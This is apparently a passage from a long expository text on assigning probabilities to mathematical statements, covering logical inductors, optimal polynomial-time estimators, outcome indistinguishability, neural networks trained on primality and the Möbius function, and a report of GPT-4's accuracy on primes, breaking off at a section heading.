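A trader is a program that issues an order each day, such as "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". An efficient trader produces its order for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order may depend on prices, including the current day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Without that condition, traders could profit at any price of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". They would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents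 or more, where it is false. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

To tell whether a trader has made money, we have to value shares in sentences not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares under every labelling of sentences as true or false that fits the published list and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These labellings play the same role as Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the labellings still possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

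For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence, the trader's possible loss grows by 50 cents a day. From then on every share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. The logical induction criterion is much more lenient than the Dutch book argument, by which the man with the pennies was irrational to pay $3.90 for a ticket on "53 is composite". A logical inductor can buy any finite number of such tickets, as long as no efficient trader can keep winning from it indefinitely.

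A trader can also profit without determining which sentences are true. If "N is prime" costs 30 cents and "N is not prime" costs 50 cents, a trader that buys both pays 80 cents and is guaranteed to receive a dollar.

To prove that logical inductors exist, Garrabrant and colleagues build one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, so it can't exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

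### Prices that run ahead of proofs

Suppose an efficient program can generate a sequence of provable sentences, one for each day. Then in any logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows. If the sentences are all refutable instead, the price tends to 0. "Logical Induction" calls this property provability induction. It holds even if the proofs are so long that the deductive process doesn't output the nth sentence or its negation until long after day n.

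The reason is that a trader could profit from any other outcome. If the price repeatedly fell below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and repeat, never risking more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

This result is useful only when every sentence in a pattern has the same answer or a fast program can find the answers. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, had already obtained it from a weaker condition on credences, but noted that their condition gave no reason to expect a credence of 10 per cent that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. They wrote that a good predictor should answer 1/10 in such cases if no polynomial-time program has a lower average squared error than one that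 always answers 1/10. The average squared error is the average Brier score, so this is the same argument that favoured 0.077 over 0.5 for six-digit numbers, but the comparison now includes every fast program and not only constant answers.

### Sequences that look random

*Logical Induction* turns this idea into a theorem. Its definition of "looks random" uses weightings, which give each day a number between 0 and 1. These numbers must add up to infinity. For instance, a weighting of 1 on odd days and 0 on even days picks out every other sentence. An efficient program must be able to produce the weighting, which may depend continuously on the market's prices.

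Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every permitted weighting w, the weighted share of truths

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to p as n grows. So no permitted method can find a subsequence in which truths are more or less common than p. Theorem 4.4.2 then states that the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

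The paper's example is the sequence of sentences "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual form, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) is too large to write out in full. If no permitted weighting can predict these digits, the price tends to 10 cents. Their unpredictability is an assumption, since it is still an open problem whether all ten digits are equally common in π, as Yuan notes.

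The theorem holds because a trader could profit from any other price. Suppose the price kept returning to 6 cents or less. The trader starts buying when the price drops below 8 cents and buys more as it approaches 6, but never holds more than one share in total of unsettled sentences. The amounts it buys form a permitted weighting, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out. Each share brings in 10 cents on average and costs at most 8, so the profits grow without limit. If the price were too high infinitely often, a similar trader would profit by selling.

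The trader needs the cap on unsettled shares to count as exploiting the market. If it bought a share every day, its loss would keep growing under the labelling that made all its unsettled shares worthless. With the cap, it may have to wait until somebody has computed the Ack(5,5)th digit of π before it can buy again.

A fixed credence can be right even when the frequency of truths never settles. In another of the paper's examples, the first sentence concerns whether one far-off digit of π is even, the next 10 all concern a second digit, the next 100 a third, and so on, so the overall share of truths can swing widely with each block. Theorem 4.4.2 doesn't apply here, but a reasoner who can't predict the digits should still give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent.

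Theorem 4.4.5 covers this case with a weaker condition on the sequence, which must hold only for patient weightings. These place at most a fixed total weight on the days from n to f(n), where the function f sets how long to wait. With a long enough wait, a patient weighting can't put most of its weight on a single block. The target can also vary from day to day. If an efficient program, possibly using the market's prices, can produce probabilities p₁, p₂, … such that the weighted average of pᵢ − tᵢ tends to 0 for every patient weighting, then the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and pₙ tends to 0.

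### Choosing a class that nobody can split

In an earlier paper, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explicitly treat the same problem as a search for a reference class. They ask for the probability that 3↑↑↑3 begins with the digit 1. This number is a gigantic power of 3, written in a notation where each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. Nobody is likely ever to find its first digit, but the share of powers of 3 that begin with 1 tends to log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1 per cent, in line with Benford's law on leading digits. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to a first digit of 1 tends to that figure over a sequence of such numbers with more and more arrows.

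A program could pass by having the figure written into it, so the paper asks for a general method. It first specifies which subsequences count. A subsequence counts if a program can decide, within a set time limit, whether each sentence belongs to it. The sequence is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p if, for every such program W and every m of at least 3, the share of truths among the first m sentences that W selects differs from p by less than

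c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

Here K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant for the whole sequence. The last factor is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 for a million. It shrinks just slowly enough that independent coin tosses would stay within the limit with probability 1. The limit is looser for longer programs because trying enough complicated selection rules will turn up one that seems to work by luck. *Logical Induction* drops this limit and requires only that the deviations tend to zero, though it adds weightings that depend on prices.

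To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for a short program that accepts the sentence, and treats all the sentences it accepts as a reference class. It then looks for a second short program that picks out part of the class with a noticeably different frequency of truths among the sentences already settled. The algorithm chooses the probability that these frequencies contradict least.

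This gives Reichenbach's advice a stopping point. The class of six-digit numbers fails as a reference class for 510,511 because a very short program can split it into even and odd numbers, and only the odd ones include primes. The class containing only 510,511 also fails, because its frequency of primes is unknown until someone determines whether 510,511 is prime. The algorithm narrows the class only as long as a fast rule picks out a subclass with a different frequency of primes. How far it narrows the class depends on the time limit, and with enough time the available rules include a primality test.

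### "n is prime" on day n

Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorems for sequences of sentences in general. The rest of this section uses their definitions to derive consequences for primes, which they do not state themselves.

On day n, an efficient trader can compute for a time proportional to some fixed power of n itself, not of the number of digits in n. Trial division needs fewer than √n divisions, so the trader can determine whether n is prime before it trades. If the market priced "n is prime" at 1/ln n on day n, the trader could buy an underpriced share whenever n is prime. On day 442,537, for example, it could pay 7.7 cents for a share that it had already verified would be worth $1.

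An efficient program can write down "n is prime" on days when n is prime and "0 = 0" on all other days. Every sentence it writes is provable, so provability induction implies that the price of "n is prime" on prime days tends to 1. Another efficient program can write "n is prime" when n is composite and "0 = 1" otherwise. Its sentences are all refutable, so the price of "n is prime" on composite days tends to 0. The inductor's average Brier score on "n is prime" therefore tends to 0, whereas a bettor who knows only the size of the numbers scores 0.071 near 442,537.

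The AKS algorithm, which determines whether a number is prime in time polynomial in its number of digits, extends this to much longer numbers. An efficient program that can write out a number with n digits, or even n³ digits, on day n can also test whether that number is prime. The inductor's price for "this number is prime" must again approach 1 for the primes in the sequence and 0 for the other numbers. So neither the prime density nor the conditional density is the right answer for any sequence of numbers that an efficient trader can write out in full.

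### Numbers too long to test

The traders remain uncertain about longer numbers. One example is the whole number formed by the first 2ⁿ digits of π. For n = 1 this is 31, which is prime, and for n = 2 it is 3,141, which is 9 × 349. By n = 20 it has more than a million digits. The sentence "this number is prime" stays short as n grows, but an efficient trader soon lacks the time even to write the number out.

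Someone who knows only the size of this number N should give a credence of 1/ln N, or about 1/(2.3 × 2ⁿ), that N is prime. On day 20 that is 1 in 2.4 million, and it halves each day. These credences add up to about 0.53 over the whole sequence, so the sequence probably contains only finitely many primes. If so, provability induction applies once the last of them has passed, and the price tends to 0.

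But 1/ln N also tends to 0, and so does 2/ln N. The theorems guarantee only that the difference between the price and the frequency tends to 0, which is true whether the market prices the nth sentence at 1/ln N, 2/ln N, or 0. A bettor offered long odds needs to know which of these prices is right.

The criterion also limits how often these prices can be very low. Suppose a trader buys √n shares of the nth sentence whenever its price on day n is below 1/n² (with a little smoothing to keep its orders continuous). The trader spends less than √n/n² dollars on any day, and less than $2.62 over all time. If the deductive process hasn't yet settled the sentence, some labelling still makes it true, and in that labelling the new shares are worth √n dollars. If the price were below 1/n² on infinitely many days when the sentence was still unsettled, the trader's possible net worth would have no upper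 limit, and it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use a similar trader to show that the price of a sentence can't tend to 0 unless the sentence is refutable.

So if each of these sentences is still unsettled on its day n, a logical inductor must from some day on give it a probability above 1/n². On day 100, if that is late enough, the probability would have to exceed 1 in 10,000, but the density of primes near a number with 2¹⁰⁰ digits is only about 1 in 3 × 10³⁰. The inductor's probability is therefore eventually too high, exceeding 1/ln N by a factor that grows without limit.

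Selling can't bring the price down to the density, because someone who sold one share of the nth sentence at 1/n² on each day n from day 2 would take in less than 65 cents in total while risking nearly $1 on every unsettled sentence. The overpricing also adds little to the log penalty. Giving 1/n² to a composite number incurs a penalty of −ln(1 − 1/n²), and from day 2 onwards these penalties add up to ln 2, or about 0.69. A standard that tolerates any finite total loss therefore doesn't force such small credences to be accurate.

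The same applies to "the nth Fermat number is prime" on day n. The competing estimates, 4/2ⁿ and e^γ(n + 2)/2ⁿ, are both far below 1/n², so we can't use the criterion to choose between them.

### Frequencies that stay away from zero

The theorems become informative when the frequency doesn't shrink. An example is the sentence "the least prime above Ack(n,n) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4". Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3, and the two are equally common in the long run. For n = 1, 2 and 3, the primes are 5, 11 and 67, so the first sentence is true and the next two are false. For larger n, nobody can find the prime. If no permitted weighting can predict the remainders, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency one half and the price tends to 50 cents.

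On any given day, this frequency differs slightly from one half. From n = 3 onwards, Ack(n,n) is 3 less than a power of 2, so the next odd number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A search for the next prime therefore tests a number with remainder 3 first, which makes that remainder slightly more likely. If we treat the odd numbers as Cramér's weighted coins, the probability of a remainder of 1 is about 1/(2 ln N) below one half, where N is Ack(n,n). This correction tends to 0, so the theorems don't require the price to include it.

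The inductor's version of the sealed envelope is the sentence "the 20 digits of π starting at the Ack(n,n)th form a prime". A computer could test a number this small at once, but nobody can find out which number it is. Of all strings of 20 digits, 2.22 per cent form primes. If the digits are unpredictable, the price of the sentence tends to 2.22 cents by Theorem 4.4.2.

If the last digit of n replaces the last of the 20 digits, a trader still can't determine the first 19 digits, but it can determine the last. A weighting can then select the days ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, when about 5.55 per cent of the sentences are true. On other days almost none are. The sequence is no longer pseudorandom with a single frequency, so Theorem 4.4.2 doesn't apply. Theorem 4.4.5 does, with pₙ equal to 0.0555 on the selected days and practically 0 on the rest, so the prices must approach these values.

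This is the conditional density that the bettor reached by looking at a number's last digit, but it no longer depends on which checks she happened to make. If any efficient program could make a useful check, some trader makes it, and the price has to reflect the result. The target for a logical inductor therefore depends on which checks are available. In these examples the only useful check is looking at the last digit, but for "n is prime" on day n, the available checks include one that settles whether n is prime.

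### Weaker traders

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that their framework doesn't depend on polynomial time. If traders may use only about n² steps on day n, for instance, the result is a "dumber" inductor that takes less time to run. This limit would not make the inductor return to 1/ln n as its probability for "n is prime", because trial division takes far fewer than n² steps. Even a limit polynomial in the number of digits of n would be too loose, since it allows the AKS primality test.

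Suppose instead that each trader can only divide n by a fixed list of small primes. The difference between price and frequency is again no help, because the prime density tends to 0 as n grows. But if the deductive process announces the answer by the next day, traders can make money from errors in the ratio of price to frequency. If a market priced every n at 2/ln n, twice the density, a trader that sold one share a day would by day one million have taken in about $157,000 and paid out $78,498, a dollar for each prime. Its profit would keep growing, and it would never have more than a day's bets unsettled. A market whose prices stayed even 10 per cent too high or too low would also eventually lose without limit.

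In this case the densities add up to infinity, so a trader can make a large profit from a small error repeated over enough primes. For the numbers made from 2ⁿ digits of π, the densities have a finite sum, and there are too few primes for anyone to profit from correcting the price. Requiring the ratio of price to density to tend to 1 would contradict the criterion for those very long numbers, because a price close to 1/ln N would fall below 1/n² and let the buyer of cheap shares exploit the market. A guarantee on ratios would therefore need a different definition of exploitation, perhaps one that gave a trader no credit for shares in unsettled sentences.

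Even with weaker traders, 1/ln n would not be the right price for each number. One trader might check only for divisibility by 2, another for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and for any bound y some trader checks every prime up to y. The market must set prices that none of them can exploit. For each y, the prices of numbers that pass the checks up to y would therefore eventually have to average about 1.781 × ln y/ln n. As n grows, this would hold for larger values of y, so the price of a number with no small factors would become an ever larger multiple of 1/ln n.

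### Calibration without a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors have a form of calibration. Suppose there are infinitely many days n on which the price of the nth sentence lies between two probabilities a and b. If the share of true sentences among these converges, its limit also lies between a and b. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. The paper's version gives partial weight to prices near the ends of the range.

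This theorem implies little about the price of "n is prime" on day n, which lies between 7 and 8 cents on only finitely many days because it approaches 0 or 1. The theorem also implies little about the very long numbers, because any range that starts at 0 eventually contains the price, the density and the frequency. It is more informative for the 20-digit strings, where it rules out a price that stays near 5 cents if only 2.22 per cent are prime.

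A reasoner that gives every six-digit number a 0.077 probability of being prime can count as calibrated, and a stronger theorem addresses this weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues show that under any permitted weighting, the average difference between the inductor's prices and the truth returns to 0 infinitely often, and stays near 0 if the frequency of truth converges. A weighting that selects odd numbers would show that 0.077 is too low for them.

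In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield objected that the theory seems to offer very little on what gives mathematicians good reason to believe a conjecture, a question he considered among the most interesting in the field. Mathematicians often trust a conjecture because it resembles something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, replied that if an efficient program can list two sequences of sentences whose corresponding members are usually both true or both false, the inductor will learn to use one sequence to predict the other. If mathematicians' hunches come from a procedure that a fast program could carry out, some trader will use that procedure, and the prices must become at least as accurate as the hunches. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies match up sentence by sentence. Yuan answered that how people reason is a separate question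 from how an ideal reasoner with limited computation should reason.

Benson-Tilsen's reply seems right about what happens eventually, but it can't help someone who has to bet on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule gives, for every provable sentence, the day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents. If there were such a rule for every threshold below a dollar, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable. It would search for a proof while watching for a price that was still too low after the day given by the rule, which would show that no proof exists. One of the two searches would always succeed, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

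The guarantees also don't constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with anything we like, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. A logical inductor could also price "510,511 is prime" at 90 cents every day up to day 510,511, and only then start following a good algorithm.

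## A small neural network trained on number patterns

A neural network is easier to judge on a stated range of numbers than a logical inductor, whose guarantees hold only in the limit. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights gradually to lower the average penalty on examples with known answers. Suppose we train one on integers labelled "prime" or "composite", with the Brier score as the penalty. For each new integer, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and we want to know what that number should be.

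One answer is the best prediction that any function of its kind could make. To state this exactly, we have to choose a distribution of integers and a class of permitted predictors. Let f(n) be 1 if n is prime and 0 if it is composite. The target is the predictor Q in the class with the smallest expected squared error,

E[(Q(n) − f(n))²],

where E is the average over the distribution. This is the expected Brier score.

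*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces the idea with a finite model in which the predictor is given only a summary of n. The function of the summary with the least expected squared error assigns each number the share of primes among numbers with the same summary. If the summary lists the results of some quick checks, this share is the density of primes conditional on those results.

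### A class that sees only n mod 30

Let the class contain every function of n mod 30, the remainder when n is divided by 30. A predictor in this class gives 7, 37 and 510,517 the same probability, because they all leave remainder 7. Every prime except 2, 3 and 5 leaves one of eight remainders (1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29), and in the long run these are equally common among primes. Thirty consecutive numbers near n contain 30/ln n primes on average, all with one of those eight remainders. The best prediction is therefore 30/(8 ln n), or 3.75/ln n, for numbers that share no factor with 30, and 0 for all other large numbers. The formula fails for small n, since it exceeds 1 below 43.

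The predictor has no information about the size of n, so the value of ln n has to come from the distribution of the numbers. There are 240,000 six-digit numbers that share no factor with 30, and they include all 68,906 six-digit primes. If the engineer uses all six-digit numbers, the best prediction for those 240,000 is therefore 28.7 per cent. If the numbers lie near 10²⁰ instead, the best prediction for those that share no factor with 30 is 8.1 per cent.

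On the six-digit numbers, the best predictor that uses only n mod 30 has an average Brier score of 0.0546. Any other function of n mod 30 scores 0.0546 plus the average squared distance between its predictions and the best ones. Predicting 7.7 per cent for every number scores 0.0707, so its average squared distance is 0.0161. We can therefore use the score alone to measure how far a network's predictions are from the best ones, if its output depends only on n mod 30.

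### A limit on running time

Kosoy's main definition limits the predictor's running time rather than the information it receives. It uses a distribution for each k, such as the uniform distribution over k-digit numbers. A polynomial-time program is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if no other polynomial-time program's expected squared error is lower by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/k. Kosoy also considers looser tolerances, and proves that under some conditions optimal estimators are calibrated and any two for the same problem differ very little on average.

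The paper opens with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You notice that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, calculate that it has about a 22 per cent chance of being prime (24 per cent without the rounding), and accept the bet. You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

The bet was a good one, but the definition doesn't yield the 24 per cent. Because the AKS algorithm tests primality in polynomial time, an optimal estimator for "n is prime", like a logical inductor, has to output values close to 0 or 1, at least on average. It can give intermediate values only for questions that no fast method can answer. Suppose N is the product of two large primes and leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Then either both primes leave 1 or both leave 3. Nobody knows a fast way to tell which, and if no fast program can do better than chance, the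 best polynomial-time prediction is about 50 per cent. To get intermediate probabilities for primality, we need to limit the estimator to a smaller class of programs than the polynomial-time ones.

### Predictions that pass every test

We can also judge a predictor by whether a tester can tell correct labels from labels generated using its predictions. The tester receives a six-digit number labelled "prime" or "composite". The label is either correct or decided by a coin that lands "prime" with the predicted probability. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, call a predictor outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if each test's probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

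Testers who can calculate only n mod 30 can't distinguish the toy predictor's labels from the true ones. A tester who can also divide by 7 might be able to, because the predictor's coin flips label some multiples of 7 greater than 7 "prime", and those numbers are all composite. These mistakes make up 1.1 per cent of all the labels, so they matter only if ε is below 0.011.

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan had already proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that such a predictor exists for any function and any class of tests. One of their two proofs builds it by repeated correction. We could start by predicting 7.7 per cent for every n. The test "n is odd and the label is prime" outputs 1 for 7.7 per cent of the true labels but for only 3.8 per cent of the coin's, so we raise the predictions for odd numbers a little and look for another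 test that gives different results on the two sets of labels. Each correction of a suitable size lowers the expected squared error by at least ε². The error starts below 1, so the process ends after at most 1/ε² corrections, or 10,000 if ε is 0.01.

How much the tester sees also matters. Suppose a predictor gives 15.3 per cent to even six-digit numbers and 0 to odd ones. Its average is right, so a tester who sees only the labels won't notice a problem. A tester who also sees the predictions will notice that the numbers given 15.3 per cent are never prime. Dwork and colleagues show that testing with visible predictions is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subset on a list as well as overall. They also define two stronger levels, one where the tester can ask for predictions on other numbers and one where the tester can read the predictor's code.

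*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) connects this to the first definition with tests that compare the predictor's penalty with a rival's. When the labels come from the coin, no rival can expect a lower penalty than the predictor, because the Brier score is proper. If the tests can't distinguish the coin's labels from the true ones, no rival can beat the predictor by more than ε on the true labels either.

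Without such tests, the guarantee is weaker. Trevisan and colleagues prove that the predictor's average absolute error is at most twice that of any function in the test class, plus a small term. On six-digit numbers, the toy predictor has an average absolute error of 0.109, while a predictor that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.077. Absolute error isn't a proper score, so the second predictor gets a lower error by rounding every probability down to 0.

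Indistinguishability has a more serious weakness when the event is rare. Near 10²⁰, only 2.17 per cent of numbers are prime, so a predictor that always outputs 0 passes every test at a tolerance of ε = 0.03. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that some predictors can pass tests far more complex than themselves, but its worked example uses ε = 0.1. At that tolerance, always outputting 0 passes for primes near any n above about 22,000. A useful standard for primes needs a tolerance well below 1/ln n.

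Dwork and colleagues also warn that a predictor can pass every efficient test and still be far from the truth. The toy predictor's 28.7 per cent, for example, is never close to the true probability that a particular number is prime, which is always 0 or 1.

### What networks learn from remainders

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. The Möbius function, μ(n), is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Every prime therefore has μ = −1, but so do some composite numbers, such as 30. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict μ(n) and whether n is squarefree. The networks had about ten million weights.

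The training set held 1.8 million numbers between 2 and 10¹³. For each number n, the network received only the remainders when n is divided by each of the first 100 primes, 2 to 541. Lowry-Duda chose this input to hide divisibility by squares, since the remainder on division by 2 doesn't show whether 4 divides n. Together, the 100 remainders determine n, so a perfect predictor exists.

The best network correctly classified numbers as squarefree or not 70.64 per cent of the time. Always answering "squarefree" would be right for 6/π², or 60.79 per cent, of numbers. Lowry-Duda then gave a network only the remainders on division by 2 and 3, and it reached 70.1 per cent.

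Parity accounts for nearly all of this. An odd number can't be a multiple of 4, so its chance of being squarefree is 6/π² ÷ 3/4, or 81.1 per cent. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so the chance for an even number is half as large, 40.5 per cent. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is therefore right 70.26 per cent of the time. Lowry-Duda calculates that a rule using divisibility by the first 25 primes reaches 70.34 per cent. The published breakdown of the network's answers covers 20,000 numbers, and chance typically shifts the accuracy in a sample of that size by about 0.3 points, so the network's lead is too small to show that it learned anything beyond parity.

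Accuracy also doesn't measure the full benefit of knowing the remainders. Knowing whether 3 divides n doesn't change the better answer in any of the four cases, so the accuracy stays at 70.26 per cent. But the chance for an odd number becomes 91.2 per cent if 3 doesn't divide it and 60.8 per cent if 3 does. With these probabilities, the average Brier score falls from 0.197 to 0.184. Two networks with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how close their probabilities are to the target.

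For μ(n), the network was right 50.98 per cent of the time, against 39.2 per cent for always answering 0. A rule that uses only n mod 6, answering 1 if neither 2 nor 3 divides n and 0 otherwise, is right 51.5 per cent of the time. The networks showed no ability to tell μ = 1 from μ = −1, so all their success came from recognizing which numbers are squarefree.

François Charton had earlier trained similar networks to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. According to Lowry-Duda, the networks quickly learned to recognize multiples of the base in which the numbers were written, using the zeros at the end. Two random numbers have no common factor greater than 1 about 60.8 per cent of the time, so always answering 1 is right that often. The last decimal digit of each number is enough to tell whether 2 or 5 divides both, and answering 1, 2, 5 or 10 accordingly is right 79 per cent of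 the time.

The form of the input can matter more than the network. Lowry-Duda relays an observation by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that a standard network given n itself slowly learns to recognize multiples of 4, 9 and 25, which is enough to tell whether n is squarefree with about 97 per cent accuracy. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) notes that an earlier study of sorting integers by their remainders reached high accuracy only when the researchers supplied arithmetic features as inputs.

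### Primes and families of primes

Experiments on primality itself have looked like failures. In *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) gave the binary digits of numbers up to 18 or 24 bits long to a program that builds decision trees. *Neural Prime Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) reports that the program found only 2.2 per cent of the primes on the 24-bit numbers. Kolpakov and Rocke attribute such results to algorithmic randomness, which would leave no pattern for a learner to find. But the primes can't literally be algorithmically random, since a short trial-division program will list them all.

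The low figure is also compatible with very good probabilities. About 6.4 per cent of numbers below 2²⁴ are prime, so the best prediction from n mod 30 is never above about 24 per cent for a typical number in that range. A program that matched this prediction exactly, but answered "prime" only when the probability passed one half, would find no primes. For the largest of these numbers, it would have to rule out every prime factor up to about 100 before answering "prime". We would need the trees' Brier score to know how well they did.

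Kakkar instead trained a network to predict whether a known prime belongs to each of seven families, including twin, isolated, Sophie Germain and safe primes. A twin prime has another prime two away from it, and an isolated prime does not. A prime p is a Sophie Germain prime if 2p + 1 is also prime, and a safe prime if (p − 1)/2 is prime. The inputs include the remainders when p is divided by each prime up to 37 and by several small composites, the size of p, and the gap back to the previous prime. Kakkar trained the network on 200,000 primes between 10⁷ and 10⁹ and measured recall, the share of a family's members that the network identifies.

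| Family | Near 5 × 10⁸ | Near 10¹² | Near 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 94.3% | 76.4% | 52.7% |
| Sophie Germain | 99.8% | 92.6% | 60.1% |
| Safe | 99.7% | 90.4% | 7.7% |
| Isolated | 80.9% | 88.7% | 98.4% |

Recall means little without the base rate, because a network that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100 per cent. Twin primes make up 12.9 per cent of the primes tested near 5 × 10⁸ and 6.9 per cent of those near 10¹⁶. Isolated primes are the primes that aren't twins, and the table shows recall rising for isolated primes and falling for twins. Kakkar regards the rise as a real improvement, since recall doesn't depend on how common a family is. But a network that answers "isolated" more often and "twin" less often will produce both changes without distinguishing the two any better.

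Remainders on division by small primes can explain the high recall within the training range. For example, 3 divides (p − 1)/2 exactly when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3. A simple rule could flag p as possibly safe if no prime up to 37 divides (p − 1)/2. It would catch every safe prime of this size, and about 35 per cent of the primes it flagged near 5 × 10⁸ would be safe. Kakkar's reported scores imply about 28 per cent for the network.

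They can't explain the collapse at 10¹⁶, where the same rule still catches every safe prime, although only about 18 per cent of the primes it flags are safe. The growing rarity of safe primes, to which Kakkar attributes the collapse, doesn't fully account for it. During training, each safe prime counted 24.9 times as much as each other prime, so an output of one half corresponds to a real probability of about 4 per cent. A network that had learned the best prediction from the remainders would therefore still have flagged the primes with an 18 per cent chance of being safe. Three runs from different random starting weights identified between 20 and 43 per cent of safe primes near 10¹⁶, which is better than 7.7 per cent but far short of the rule.

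### Objections to the target

The best prediction depends on the distribution of the numbers. Engineers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If the training set is half six-digit primes and half six-digit composites, the best prediction for a number that shares no factor with 30 is 83 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent when six-digit numbers are drawn uniformly. Each figure is correct for its own distribution, but a network trained on the balanced set will be badly calibrated on uniformly drawn numbers. A network could also match the best prediction up to 10⁹ and still fail at 10¹⁶, because matching it in one range doesn't determine the network's predictions outside that range.

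Choosing the class is harder. A list of which six-digit numbers are prime takes 900,000 yes-or-no entries, and a network with millions of weights may be able to store them. If it can, and the class contains every function the network can represent, the target for each six-digit number is close to 0 or 1, as it would be for an omniscient reasoner. If the class contains only the function that training produced, every network meets its target. The most useful classes seem to be those whose best prediction we can calculate independently, such as the functions of n mod 30. A network that scores clearly below 0.0546 on six-digit numbers it hasn't seen must be using something more than n mod 30.

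For some classes, a theorem gives the answer. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, considers sums of chosen digits in a prime base, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the base. In base 2, this remainder shows whether the number of 1s among the chosen digits is even or odd. For large numbers, a few of these sums give essentially no information about primality beyond what the last digit gives. In base 2, the best prediction from them is therefore about 2/ln n for odd n and 0 for even n.

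Practical training methods may also fail to find the best predictor, even if it exists. Kosoy proves that when labelled examples are easy to produce, as they are for primes, a search can find a program that is nearly the best of those up to a given length. The search runs all of these programs on the examples and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. Engineers instead train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty.

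Pozdnyakov proves that a noisy version of gradient descent fails to learn the Möbius function μ. The network may have any number of layers, and its inputs are either n's remainders for many primes or its digits in a fixed prime base. If the number of training steps and the precision of each step grow no faster than a power of the number of inputs, the chance of doing noticeably better than always answering 0 tends to zero. This is consistent with Lowry-Duda's experiments, because a network could still learn which numbers are squarefree without learning the sign of μ.

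This theorem doesn't cover primality, where checking a single small remainder already improves on the flat density. It also doesn't cover the transformers researchers usually train, which learn their own representation of the digits and are trained with a different form of gradient descent. Pozdnyakov expects these to fail on the Möbius function too. Lowry-Duda has set a challenge that would test this: train a model that tells μ = 1 from μ = −1 more than 51 per cent of the time, using only inputs computable in time polynomial in the number of digits.

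## GPT-4 on 500 primes in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had become much worse at recognizing primes within three months. They asked the March and June versions about the same 500 numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

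The paper's test used 500 different numbers, all prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. The number 17,077 was only the paper's example, but Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…*, incorrectly reported in Fortune that the researchers had asked about it repeatedly.

### A changed default

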